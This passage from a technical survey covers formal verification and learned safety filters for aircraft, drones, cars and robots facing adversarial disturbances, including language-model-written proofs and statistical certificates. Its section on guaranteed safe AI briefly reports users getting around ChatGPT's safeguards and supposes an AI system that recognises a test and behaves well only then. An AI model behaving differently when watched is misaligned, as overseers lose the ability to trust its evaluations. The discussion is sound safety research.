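The warning time the pilot needs depends on this difference. Suppose a_max is half of g and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute relative to the intruder. If the intruder can accelerate at a quarter of g, the pilot needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. At three eighths of g, it takes 7.1 seconds. If the intruder can also accelerate at half of g, it can match every climb, and the pilot can't gain any height.

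Model 7's condition is even stricter because the pilot must also keep the relative acceleration below an upper limit a_up. The pilot's own acceleration therefore has to lie between a_lo + c and a_up − c, and this interval contains more than one value only if a_up > a_lo + 2c. If a_up is g/2 and a_lo is g/4, the intruder's limit c must be less than g/8.

The equations contain only the relative climb rate, so they cannot express the physical limit on how fast each aircraft can climb. If an intruder kept accelerating upward, the pilot would have to do the same, and after half a minute at a quarter of g both would be climbing at over 14,000 feet per minute. The theorem is therefore more credible for brief encounters than for the unlimited durations it formally covers.

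The models also contain no wind. A gust that affected only one aircraft would change the relative climb rate in the same way as the intruder's acceleration, so a designer could allow for it by raising c. This would reduce the pilot's net authority.

### When both pilots want to avoid the collision

Treating the intruder as an opponent is safe but pessimistic, since its pilot also wants to survive. Suppose two identical aircraft meet at the same height and each can accelerate vertically at a quarter of g. If the intruder is adversarial, the other aircraft can't guarantee any separation. If the two cooperate, with one climbing and the other descending, they are 100 feet apart after 3.5 seconds.

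*Three-player Differential Game Logic* addresses this problem by giving each player its own goal. The two-player logic is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's success is always the other's failure. The article argues that this assumption gives overly conservative results when players share a safety goal but otherwise have different goals. In the new logic, players can form coalitions, and a formula can express that a coalition can achieve all its members' goals whatever the other players do. For two drones in wind, one could ask whether the drones can avoid each other by working together, and whether one drone can avoid the other without its cooperation.

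In the article's example, a car driver and a motorcyclist both need the last five litres of petrol at a filling station. The driver can win together with the attendant but not alone, because the attendant might sell the petrol to the motorcyclist.

A formula about three players can always be rewritten as one about two, by treating a coalition as one player and everyone else as the other. The logic therefore makes such properties easier to state and prove but adds no expressive power. Nobody had yet implemented it in a theorem prover when the article appeared.

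A guarantee for a coalition also depends on its members cooperating. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany although both had received instructions from TCAS. Cleaveland and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of TCAS for assuming that the two aircraft always receive opposite advisories. Their own proofs don't need this assumption. A sensible design might use cooperation to reduce alerts, but keep the aircraft far enough apart for the worst case.

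### From a winning strategy to a program

In Model 1, the pilot accelerates at a_lo until the climb rate reaches its target, then holds that rate. This strategy is already close to a program. In Bohrer and Platzer's constructive logic, every proof yields such a strategy, and one can also substitute it for the player's choices in the game, a step they call *inlining*.

They illustrate the logic with a variant of the cart that two players push, in which the pushes set the cart's velocity directly. The player who chooses second can keep the cart still by always choosing the opposite push. Inlining replaces the second player's choice with this rule. Only the first player's choices remain open, so the game becomes an ordinary model of a controller in an unpredictable environment.

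This is useful because such ordinary models have more advanced tools. Engineers can already generate monitoring software from a proof about an ordinary model and compile it with a verified compiler, but no equivalent existed for games. Bohrer and Platzer show that inlining would, in principle, let games use the existing tools, but they don't present working software that does this.

The logic requires every strategy to be computable from exact real numbers, and such a function must be continuous. The pilot's rule violates this because it jumps from a_lo to zero at the target climb rate. A program can meet the requirement by allowing either command in a narrow band around the target, but the proof must then show that both are safe there.

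### Computing all the safe commands

A single strategy is often more restrictive than an operator wants. The drone at the dam is safe if it flies away from the wall at full power, but many gentler manoeuvres would also be safe. A *control envelope* specifies which commands keep the vehicle safe in each state. Any controller that stays within the envelope is safe, even if it is too complicated to verify directly.

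*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that computes such envelopes. The engineer supplies the equations of motion, a short list of possible actions and the safety condition, but leaves blank the conditions under which the controller may take each action. The best way to fill in the blanks follows from a game in which the controller picks an action and the opponent decides how long it lasts, up to a time T, before the controller can pick again. This game can last for any number of rounds, so a program that worked through it round by round might never finish.

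CESAR avoids the problem by restricting the controller. It starts with controllers that pick one action and keep it forever. For a train, the useful action is to brake. CESAR then calculates when the train can accelerate for one more interval and still have enough room to brake. The result is the same as Platzer and Quesel's condition for a train with a reaction delay and no disturbance. They had found their conditions by hand, whereas CESAR computed its result in 14 seconds.

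Sometimes no single action is safe forever. In one test problem, a robot in an L-shaped corridor can move only left or down. If it starts in the horizontal part, it has to go left and then turn down at the corner before it reaches a dead end. CESAR therefore also analyzes controllers that switch actions a limited number of times. The robot travels at most VT between decisions, where V is its speed and T is the maximum time between decisions. If the corridor is wider than VT, the robot always gets a chance to turn while it is at the corner. If the corridor is narrower, the robot could pass the corner between two decisions, so CESAR does not classify the horizontal part as safe.

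CESAR produced envelopes for all eight test problems in 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X then proved each one correct in under a minute. For six of them, the researchers also showed, using optimality tests done by hand, that no more permissive envelope exists. Larger problems could take far longer, because the time needed for the underlying algebra can grow doubly exponentially. The opponent in CESAR's games controls only the timing, so the games do not include gusts.

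*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all hybrid games, including those in which the opponent can set a disturbance. Their program gives each step of the game a formula that describes states from which the controller can still win. The controller may take any option that leads to a state satisfying the next formula.

In one example, an object has to stay at x > 0 while it moves at velocity v for as long as the opponent chooses. Before each move, the controller can either add a number a to v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v in return for choosing a new value of a. The formulas allow the second option only if v is at least 1. Otherwise the velocity would become negative, and the opponent could wait until the object reached zero.

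### Proofs written by a language model

Expert labour is the main resource the larger proofs require. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025, can do this work. GPT-5 analyses the game, then proposes a tactic, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again.

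The five test problems concerned a predator and its prey, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the coolant system of a nuclear power plant and an electrical oscillator. KeYmaera X's existing automation could not prove any of them. GPT-5 found proofs for all five, within a limit of 24 dollars per problem. It solved only two when it received the full record of earlier attempts instead of a summary. A human expert took three days to prove the coolant problem, while one group of four parallel GPT-5 runs took 47 minutes and cost about 7 dollars.

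In the predator–prey problem, a forest department has to keep both populations above a minimum. It can add animals from time to time, but the opponent decides how long it has to wait between opportunities. In GPT-5's proof, the department adds enough animals to reach a balance point, where the populations stay constant however long the opponent waits. GPT-5 had to supply the number of animals to add and the invariant that shows the strategy works in every round. It also worked around a bug in KeYmaera X that blocked a valid step.

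Finding the tangents for the airship required similar insight, but none of the five problems involves an aircraft or wind. More capable models have come out since GPT-5, so AI can probably do more now than these results show.

A language model can make many mistakes without making the final theorem less reliable, because KeYmaera X checks every step. People still have to make sure that the theorem describes the right problem. In these experiments, they wrote the equations of motion, the rules of the game and the safety condition. For an aircraft in wind, they would also have to choose the disturbance bound, and KeYmaera X would accept an AI-written proof even if that bound were too low.

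Kabra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to help compute control envelopes, including the starting conditions under which a strategy works. Given a person's plain-language description of the desired kind of solution, the program succeeded on four of the five problems and used up its 10-dollar budget on the fifth, the coolant system. When the researchers removed the initial planning step, it produced verified envelopes for three problems, but one was not the solution the person had asked for. The proof checker could not detect this because the envelope was correct and only the informal description ruled it out.

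## Learned and unpredictable controllers under a verified supervisor

A proof that the airship has a winning strategy does not show that a neural network steering it is safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained such a network by trial and error, in randomly varying turbulence, on a version of Platzer's airship problem. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. But when the researchers compared its commands with a proven safety condition, they found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space.

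The simulation had not revealed this because only particular sequences of gusts lead to a crash, and random turbulence almost never produces them. Suppose each gust is equally likely to blow in any direction, regardless of the previous one. The chance that ten gusts in a row blow within 30 degrees of the direction to the obstacle is then about 1 in 60 million. A simulation of 30,000 steps would probably not include such a sequence, but the opponent in the game can choose it at any time.

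In the airship's equation x′ = v + py + rz, the game's proof covers every turbulence z within the limit, however erratic, but it relies on one particular choice of the control y. A network may choose a different y. If nothing is known about the network, the worst case is that it steers toward the obstacle at full power. The propeller then adds to the turbulence instead of countering it. With p = 0.75 and r = 0.5, their combined strength is 1.25, which exceeds the steady wind of 1, so a collision is possible from every starting position.

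Engineers can overrule the network when necessary, prove that its commands are always acceptable, or limit its share of the thrust and treat that share as turbulence.

### Overruling the network

A *supervisor* is a component that lets another controller act freely and overrides it when safety requires. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, base theirs on the value function V, which gives the worst-case safety margin from each state. Their switching law is:

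- if V(x) > 0, carry out the learned controller's command;
- otherwise, carry out the safe command.

The safe command is the one that does most to raise V against the worst disturbance, as in the Isaacs equation. The network can be of any kind and can keep learning during flight.

The law is easiest to justify with a small positive threshold ε instead of zero. Let V be the value for flights of unlimited length, and assume that the disturbance stays within its bound. In every state where V is at least zero, the safe command then keeps V from falling. Suppose that a vehicle starts with V above ε and that V later drops below ε. Since V changes continuously, there is a last moment before the drop at which V equals ε. From then on the supervisor applies the safe command, so V cannot fall, which contradicts the drop. (Points where V has a kink need a more careful argument.)

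This proof has a gap when the threshold is exactly zero, because it would need the safe command to work in states whose value is just below zero, where it may fail.

For the drone at the dam, V is the distance from the wall, so the rule "fly away at full power within 5 metres" is a supervisor with ε = 5.

The proof also assumes that the supervisor reacts instantly. If the network always flew toward the wall, an instant supervisor would have to switch back and forth infinitely fast at the threshold. A real one checks at intervals, so it has to look ahead. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, describe a version that accepts a command only if the vehicle will still be in the safe set at the next check, whatever the disturbance does. If the drone's computer checks ten times a second, it can accept a rotor velocity u at distance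 x when

x + 0.1(u − 2) > 0.

This lets the drone fly toward the wall at full power until it is half a metre away. That is safe in the model, but few operators would be comfortable with it.

### Living at the edge of the safe set

Training often rewards speed or short routes, which can produce a controller that keeps its course until the supervisor overrides it. The vehicle then spends much of its time at the edge of the safe set, where it has no protection against a disturbance slightly above the bound.

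The vehicle in the earlier example brakes from 10 metres per second with a = 3. If the disturbance can cancel at most w = 1 of the braking, the vehicle can stop within 25 metres, so the supervisor lets the network hold the vehicle's speed until the gap shrinks to that distance. If the disturbance actually cancels 1.1, the vehicle hits the wall at 2.2 metres per second. If it cancels 2, the impact speed is 7.1 metres per second. A controller that began to brake at 50 metres would have stopped in time in both cases.

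Fisac and colleagues prove that, for any level α of at least zero, the vehicle can stay among the states where V is at least α if the assumed bound is right wherever V equals α. The bound can be wrong elsewhere because the vehicle would have to pass through a state where V equals α to leave. If the bound becomes doubtful near the edge, the supervisor can therefore intervene earlier, at a higher level where the bound still looks reliable.

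To judge this, their supervisor estimates the disturbance during flight by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured motion. It then uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements, to calculate a likely range for the disturbance in other states. The researchers tried this on a small quadrotor. The guarantee is partly probabilistic because the true disturbance may lie outside the calculated range.

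The method can fail in gusty wind because it treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state. Suppose the drone measures a push of 1.5 metres per second, and the bound is 2. If the push changes by at most 0.1 metres per second for each metre of flight, and the drone moves at no more than 5 metres per second, the push will stay within the bound for at least another second. But this calculation is valid only if the push at each place doesn't change over time. A gust can arrive while the drone hovers, so earlier measurements at the same spot may give no warning.

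Oh and colleagues reduce the time at the edge by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. Each command must preserve at least a set fraction of the current margin until the next check, even in the worst case, and the filter picks the acceptable command closest to the one the network wanted. With a fraction of 90% and ten checks a second, the drone's rotor velocity must satisfy

u ≥ 2 − x.

The drone may still approach at full power when it is 5 metres from the wall, but at 1 metre it must push away with a speed of at least 1 metre per second. In calm air it therefore gets no closer than 2 metres, and in the strongest wind it approaches the wall more and more slowly.

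In simulations of a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and an adversarial disturbance, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the gradual filter, in 38% with the switching supervisor and in 16% with no filter. Neither filter had a safety proof, because both used value functions learned by neural networks. With an exact value function, the switching supervisor would also have kept the robot safe. It probably did worse because it waits until the estimated safety margin has almost run out, when a small error in the estimate is most dangerous.

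### Disturbances that depend on the command

Fisac and colleagues assume, to keep the presentation simple, that the disturbance has the same effect whatever the controller does. This may be false near a wall, because the rotors stir up the air.

Suppose that the drone's rotors lose up to 40% of the velocity they are commanded to produce, and that the wind still adds up to 2 metres per second toward the wall. While the network commands at most 1 metre per second, the loss and the wind together never exceed 2.4. An engineer who measured the disturbance on such flights would conclude that the rotors can overcome it, because the supervisor can command up to 3. But when the supervisor commands full power in an emergency, the loss can reach 1.2 and the total 3.2, so the drone can drift into the wall.

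The game of Oh and colleagues lets the disturbance react to the command, so it can represent this effect, but the designer still has to know about the effect and include it in the model or simulator. Test flights should therefore include the safe command, at full power and near the obstacles where the supervisor would use it.

### Proving that the network's commands are safe

A supervisor needs a value function or another description of the safe commands, and it has to work correctly throughout the flight. Some engineers would rather establish before take-off that the network never issues an unsafe command. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer do this by starting from a control envelope that someone has already proved safe. From the envelope they derive a condition on the network alone:

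if the state satisfies the invariant, the network's command lies within the envelope.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a simple example. A car at position p must keep p > 0, sets its velocity v directly, and chooses a new velocity at least once every T seconds. The condition on the network is

p > 0 → p + Tv > 0.

If this holds for every p, the car is safe on trips of any length, because each command keeps p positive until the next decision, when the same condition applies again. The proof of the envelope already covers the car's motion, so the engineer only has to analyse the network. Without an envelope, this analysis would not be enough. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, points out that testing a network in isolation cannot establish that the controlled system stays safe over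 time.

The condition has to hold for infinitely many states, but for common networks a program can check it one region of states at a time. These networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Within a region where the same units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Most programs for checking networks cannot handle the squared speed in braking distances, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and then check every apparent violation exactly. The number of regions can double with each additional unit, and the largest networks they checked had 270 units.

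They applied the method to neural networks that advise pilots about climbing and descending to avoid collisions, the problem that ACAS X addresses. The previous advisory determines which of eight networks gives the next one. For intruders in level flight, they proved two networks safe, those that follow "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The other six each gave unsafe advice in between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one case, a network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The proofs do not cover the networks' decisions to give no advisory, and even the two networks proved safe can fail if the intruder climbs or descends.

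A failed proof is still useful because the program lists every region where the controller gives unsafe commands. One cruise-control network gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. After further training that started more often from those states, the researchers could prove it safe except at very short distances, where an emergency brake could take over.

Prebet and colleagues studied a car following another on a motorway. The car in front may brake or accelerate at any time within its limits, so its motion replaces wind as the adversarial disturbance. The envelope allows for a reaction time of up to T and for brakes that sometimes deliver only a guaranteed minimum force. Under the first network's control, the following car crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs in which the car in front braked hard. With a supervisor derived from the envelope, it never crashed.

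The researchers then trained a second, smaller network in traffic where emergency braking was common. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but the formal check found 11,059 regions in which its commands were unsafe. Simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes when the car in front braked. By the usual statistical bound, 1,000 runs without a crash imply only that the crash rate is probably below 0.3% for starting positions drawn the same way.

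### Small errors that break a correct proof

These proofs assume that the network outputs an exact number and that the motors carry it out perfectly. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that some envelopes fail if there is any error. They consider a robot that can stand still or move toward an obstacle at distance p, but cannot reverse. Any speed v with p − Tv ≥ 0 is safe in the model. But once the robot reaches p = 0, the slightest unintended movement causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't solve this, because small errors can add up until the distance is gone.

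They describe the problem as a game in which the controller chooses v and an opponent adds an error of up to δ. A robot that can reverse wins by choosing v so that p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, which means backing away slightly when it is very close. One of the earlier study's cruise-control envelopes failed this test, and the researchers had to modify it. They could then generate a low-precision version of the network whose rounding errors stayed below the δ that the proof allows.

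### Counting the learned part as turbulence

The opponent can also account for a learned module, whose effect can be much larger than a rounding error. A designer can give the module a limited share of the thrust and assume that it always uses that share in the worst possible way. The proof then requires a reliable limit on the share but no information about the network.

Take the airship with a propeller speed of 0.75, turbulence of up to 0.5 and a steady wind of 1. If the learned module controls 0.1 of the propeller speed, the verified controller keeps 0.65. In the worst case, the module pushes toward the obstacle together with the turbulence, so the disturbance bound rises to 0.6. The net authority falls from 0.25 to

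0.65 − 0.6 = 0.05.

The danger zone now extends 20 obstacle radii upwind instead of 4.

| Propeller speed given to the learned module | Net authority | Danger zone upwind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 radii |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 6.7 radii |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 radii |
| 0.125 | 0 | endless |

The danger zone grows so much because the learned module's share of the control is taken from the verified controller and added to the opponent. In calmer air it grows much less. If the turbulence reaches only 0.25, the same module moves the end of the danger zone from 2 radii to 3.3.

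A supervisor would usually be better for this airship because it could leave the network in full control everywhere outside the original danger zone. But it has to detect in time that the airship is approaching the zone. If the learned module has a fixed share instead, the airship can still steer in a constant direction without measuring its position again. A fixed share also covers a module whose behaviour depends on the wind or on the verified controller's commands, because the opponent may react to both.

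### Errors in the estimated state

The supervisor and the verified network both depend on an accurate estimate of the vehicle's position. For the drone at the dam, switching half a metre earlier easily handles an error of up to half a metre. In general, errors are harder to handle because they may also lead the vehicle to choose the wrong manoeuvre. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) explain in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the usual game assumes the controller sees the true state, and that removing this assumption changes the game fundamentally.

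They leave that game for future work and analyse a controller that is already fixed. The opponent therefore chooses both the disturbance and the estimation error, and the Isaacs equation contains a minimum but no maximum. If the controller is a neural network, a program first calculates the range of commands it could issue in each state, given every possible estimation error. The opponent may then choose any command in that range. This still treats the network as a disturbance, but more precisely, because the range is narrow wherever the estimation error has little effect on the network's command.

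In one example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and asked how large an error the steering could tolerate over 20 seconds. They could guarantee safety for error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. When the limit covered 99.7%, the worst errors within it could take the aircraft off the runway, although the aircraft remained safe with a different choice of steering parameters.

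At 99.68% coverage, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits, assuming the camera takes ten images a second and the errors are independent. One such error would probably do no harm, but the guarantee would no longer apply to that run.

The second example is a rover that drives in the dark. The error in its estimated position can grow by 10 centimetres a second in each direction until it turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. The researchers computed how long the rover can safely drive without lights from each state, and used the result to decide when to turn them on. They also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state, but these simulations missed many of the states from which a worst-case error leads to a collision.

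These computations use grids with three or four variables, so they share the limits of other grid methods.

### Could the same approach make AI safe in general?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide similar guarantees. The proposal has three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification or gives another quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. For the airship, the world model is the equation of motion with its limits, and the specification is to stay outside the obstacle.

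Dalrymple and colleagues base much of their case on the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. The networks for the airship and the motorway support their argument, since both performed perfectly in random simulations but failed a formal check.

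Critics consider the world model the weakest part of this approach. The proof for the airship needs only one short equation and a few limits, whereas a proof that an AI system never harms anyone would need a model of people and of everything the system might do to them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally.

The motorway study shows that a model can easily differ from the system it represents, even with two cars in a single lane. By default, the simulator's brake command lowered the car's target speed by one step, so the car accelerated if the target was still above its current speed. The proof therefore did not apply to the default settings, and the researchers had to change them. Later, 221 simulated crashes happened even though the car braked as the proof requires. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared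 with finer steps. In that case the model was more accurate than the simulator, but Prebet and colleagues warn that this will not always be so.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It can overestimate what might happen, or consist of several models that disagree. The airship's model is already cautious in this way, since it bounds the turbulence without predicting it. But caution uses up control authority, as it did for the airship when the turbulence bound reached the propeller's speed. For an AI system that influences people and institutions, a bound wide enough to be credible might rule out every useful action.

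Another possible answer is to monitor the model's assumptions during operation, as Fisac and colleagues do, and switch to a safe action when those assumptions look doubtful. This works for a drone that can retreat from a wall. A general AI system could stop and hand over to a person, but that would not undo harm from actions it had already taken.

Making proofs easier to produce will not settle the disagreement, because a proof checker cannot verify that a model's assumptions hold. For a vehicle in wind, engineers can at least check the most important assumption by measuring the wind. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the effects of an AI system on society, so success with aircraft is only weak evidence that the broader proposal can work.

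## Learned solutions of the game and statistical certificates

Grids become impractical beyond about five variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function of larger games. A network needs no grid, so its size depends mainly on how complicated the value function is. However, this approach gives no proof of safety, because training fits hundreds of thousands of numbers without ensuring that the network's output has the right sign in any particular state. Engineers can test the network on random flights and calculate how often it fails, but this supports a weaker claim than the one Platzer proved for the airship.

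### Training a network on the Isaacs equation

Nobody has a table of correct values for a nine-variable game, so a network cannot learn by copying them. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, use the Isaacs equation instead. Their network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate V. If a crash at any moment counts, the true value satisfies

min(V_t + max over y of min over z of f(x, y, z) · DV, g(x) − V) = 0,

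where g(x) is the current safety score. This is another way to write the game that the wind can freeze. Training has five steps.

1. Fit the network to the final scores, which are known.
2. Draw 65,000 random states, at times close to the end of the game.
3. Calculate the network's slopes at each of them, put the slopes into the equation and measure how far the left side is from zero. This error is the *residual*.
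4. Adjust the network to make the residuals smaller.
5. Repeat 100,000 times, gradually including earlier times.

The final scores matter because a low enough constant function also satisfies the equation. The slopes matter too, and the most common kind of network represents them badly because it is made of flat pieces. Bansal and Tomlin build their network from sine waves, which reduced the error about tenfold.

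On the game between two aircraft described earlier, the network put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary after 16 hours of training on one graphics processor. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same game with six variables instead of three. The three extra variables would multiply the work of solving the game on a grid with 100 points per axis by a million. The network took 17 hours to train and was about as accurate as before.

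Bansal and Tomlin also solved a nine-variable game in which one aircraft pursues two others. Their network found positions from which the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide with each other. Engineers usually analyse such encounters one pair at a time, which misses these positions. Bansal and Tomlin had no exact solution for comparison, and they acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make a safety guarantee difficult.

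A small residual does not prevent a dangerous mistake. Take the drone between two walls 20 metres apart, in a wind that is 1 metre per second stronger than its rotors. With τ seconds left, its true value is 10 − |x| − τ. Suppose the network instead learns

10 − |x| − 0.95τ.

With 10.4 seconds left, the network classifies a drone in the middle as safe when the wind can force a crash. The true value there is −0.4, but the network gives +0.12. This error occurs even though the final scores are exactly right and the residual is only 0.05 almost everywhere.

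Random sampling can also miss small regions of unsafe states. Drawing 65,000 states 100,000 times gives 6.5 billion samples, but in nine dimensions that is only as dense as a grid with about 12 points per axis.

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated flights to the training. From a random state, the program tries 100 variations of the vehicle's commands while the opponent follows the current network. It keeps the best flight and refines it ten times. The smallest safety margin along that flight estimates the value. The program then swaps the roles and searches for the opponent's best inputs. The network is trained to match both sets of estimates and to satisfy the equation.

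They tested this on a pursuit game between two cars, which is still simple enough to solve on a grid. Unsafe states made up 7.51% of the volume they examined. MADR's network classified 7.82% of the volume as unsafe. DeepReach without the simulated flights classified only 4.60% as unsafe, so it missed a large part of the unsafe states.

Their test with wind used a simulated quadrotor with 13 variables, which had to avoid a pillar at high speed while forces and torques pushed it off course. It stayed safe in 98.9% of 100,000 flights, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS, a rival method, but it still failed in about 1,100 flights. The hardware tests were pursuit games with wheeled robots, small indoor drones and a remote-controlled humanoid, and none involved wind.

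### Training a controller and an opponent against each other

ISAACS (2023), short for Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety, learns by trial and error in a simulator and needs no equation of motion. This helps with legged robots, whose contacts with the ground are hard to describe in a formula. In work that builds on ISAACS, Oh and colleagues describe the training, which uses three networks. The first outputs the control y. The second takes y as an input and outputs the disturbance z. The third, called the *critic*, estimates Q(x, y, z), the smallest safety margin that will follow if the players choose y and z now and then return to their usual strategies.

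After each simulated step, the program compares the critic's estimate with

the smaller of g(next state) and Q(next state, next y, next z),

and moves the estimate toward this number. (The actual formula also gives slightly less weight to the distant future.) It then adjusts the controller to raise Q and the disturbance to lower it. All three networks keep changing, so each of them learns from the others' temporary mistakes, and training can become unstable.

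A later extension, the *gameplay filter* (2024), uses the trained networks while the robot is moving. Before accepting a command, it simulates the robot carrying out that command and then switching to the learned safe controller, with the learned disturbance working against it. If the simulation ends in a failure, the safe controller takes over. This catches some errors in the critic because the filter checks the simulated motion itself, but it misses attacks that the learned disturbance never found.

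Oh and colleagues try to make the disturbance harder to beat by having it learn faster than the controller, so that it can adapt as the controller's behaviour changes. They then train it further against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs, because a disturbance trained against only one controller may fail to exploit the mistakes of another.

In their test on a simulated four-legged robot, the disturbance could push with up to 50 newtons anywhere on the torso. The robot with the gradual filter stayed safe in all 50 trials, which all used the same learned disturbance. By the usual statistical bound, this shows with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 6% of such trials. The accompanying theorem covers only disturbance strategies close to the learned one, and it assumes that none of these does more damage. If a push from the left reduces the robot's clearance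 by 1 centimetre and a push from the right reduces it by 3, training that has settled on the left may never find the push from the right, because small changes to the strategy do not reduce the clearance further.

They also tested a pendulum with two variables, whose true safe set can be computed on a grid. The learned safe set nearly matched the true one, and all 20 runs that started near its edge stayed safe against a numerically computed worst disturbance. This test gives better evidence about the opponent than the robot test does, but for a much easier problem.

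### Testing the extreme inputs instead of calculating slopes

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, combine parts of both approaches. Each player's best input is usually at one of its limits, as with the pilots who turn as sharply as possible, so their program simulates one short step at each limit and compares the network's values for the two resulting states. The vehicle takes the input that leads to the higher value, and the disturbance takes the one that leads to the lower. The program therefore doesn't need the value function's slopes, which are unreliable at kinks.

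The program divides the game into short time windows and works backward from the last. For each window, it trains a network, corrects it with simulated flights and then freezes it. The frozen network's values serve as the final scores for the window just before it. During the correction, labeling an unsafe state safe counts as a larger error than labeling a safe state unsafe.

In one test, two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle from opposite directions within 8 seconds. They succeeded in 99.7% of 100,000 runs, compared with 2.5% and 3.5% for two earlier learning methods. With a single network instead of separate windows, the success rate fell to 9%. Feng and colleagues also solved problems with 40 and 80 variables. These tests show that the method can handle many variables, but none included a disturbance, so they don't show whether it can do so against an opponent. The largest game with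 an opponent had ten variables.

For the hardware test, Feng and colleagues trained the filter against an opponent that could make a model race car drift sideways and weaken its steering and acceleration. They then put the learned filter on a real car, on a track it had not seen. With the filter, the car completed 10 laps without a collision. Without it, the car hit something three times in the first lap. The comparison is convincing, but a car that crashes once every 20 laps would also often complete 10 laps without a collision.

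### What 13,809 flights without a failure establish

A designer can make a stronger statement by simulating many more flights. Suppose she has a trained controller and a fixed set of states that the network classifies as safe. She draws 13,809 starting states from this set at random, simulates a flight from each, and sees no failure.

If more than 0.1% of the starts led to failure, each flight would succeed with a probability below 0.999. The probability that all of them succeed would then be below

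0.999^13,809 ≈ 0.000001,

or one in a million. She can therefore say with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.1% of the starts fail. The two percentages mean different things. The 0.1% limits the share of bad starts, and the 99.9999% expresses how unlikely it is that a lucky sample misled her.

Reducing the chance of a misleading sample from one in a million to one in a billion takes only 50% more flights, but showing that at most 0.01% of starts fail would take ten times the original number. A test planned in advance to allow a single failure would need about 16,700 flights to reach the original conclusion.

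Usually some flights do fail at first. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use the failures to shrink the set. Their program draws random starts with a learned value above some threshold δ and simulates them. If any fail, it raises δ to the highest value among the failures and draws a new sample. It stops when a whole sample succeeds, typically after three or four rounds. They use a more cautious formula for the number of starts,

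N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

where ε is the permitted share of failures and β is the permitted chance of a misleading sample. With ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 75,683 starts per round.

One test of the procedure used a network whose training was deliberately stopped early. The network had to steer a small car around an obstacle with a radius of 25 centimetres. After four rounds, δ had risen to 0.37, so the certified set contained only states for which the network predicted a clearance of more than 37 centimetres. A poor network therefore reduces the usable space, but the certificate is still valid.

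Certification can also show that a network's safe set is mostly wrong. Feng and colleagues tried to certify three networks for a quadrotor flying through a gate, allowing a 1% failure rate. The ISAACS network classified 68% of all states as safe, but no part of that set passed. Their own network classified only 3.7% as safe, and nearly all of that set passed. The small figure was realistic because failure was unavoidable from most of the random starting states.

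The limit of 0.1% applies to starts drawn in the same way as in the test, so the share of real flights that fail may differ. If the bad starts surround the drone's launch pad, every flight from there could fail. The bad starts can also span a wide range of each variable. In a problem with six variables, a block that covers 32% of the range of every variable makes up only 0.1% of the volume.

Supervisors tend to leave the vehicle near the edge of its safe set, where the failure rate can be higher than the average over the whole set. If bad starts make up 0.1% of the volume and all lie in its outermost 1%, one start in ten there fails. The certificate also covers only flights as long as the simulated ones, which in these studies often last a few seconds. The states that a longer flight passes through are not a random sample from the set, so the certificate can't be extended by applying it to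 each state in turn.

### When the opponent is too weak

Lin and Bansal's model contains no disturbance. In a game, each simulated flight also needs an opponent, and the certificate covers only that opponent. Suppose the drone at the dam can fly through the air at up to 3 metres per second and the wind can reach 4. The best opponent can push the drone into the wall from any distance, given enough time, so no start is safe. But if the learned opponent produces gusts of only 2 metres per second, the drone escapes every time, and the designer sees 13,809 successes and obtains her certificate.

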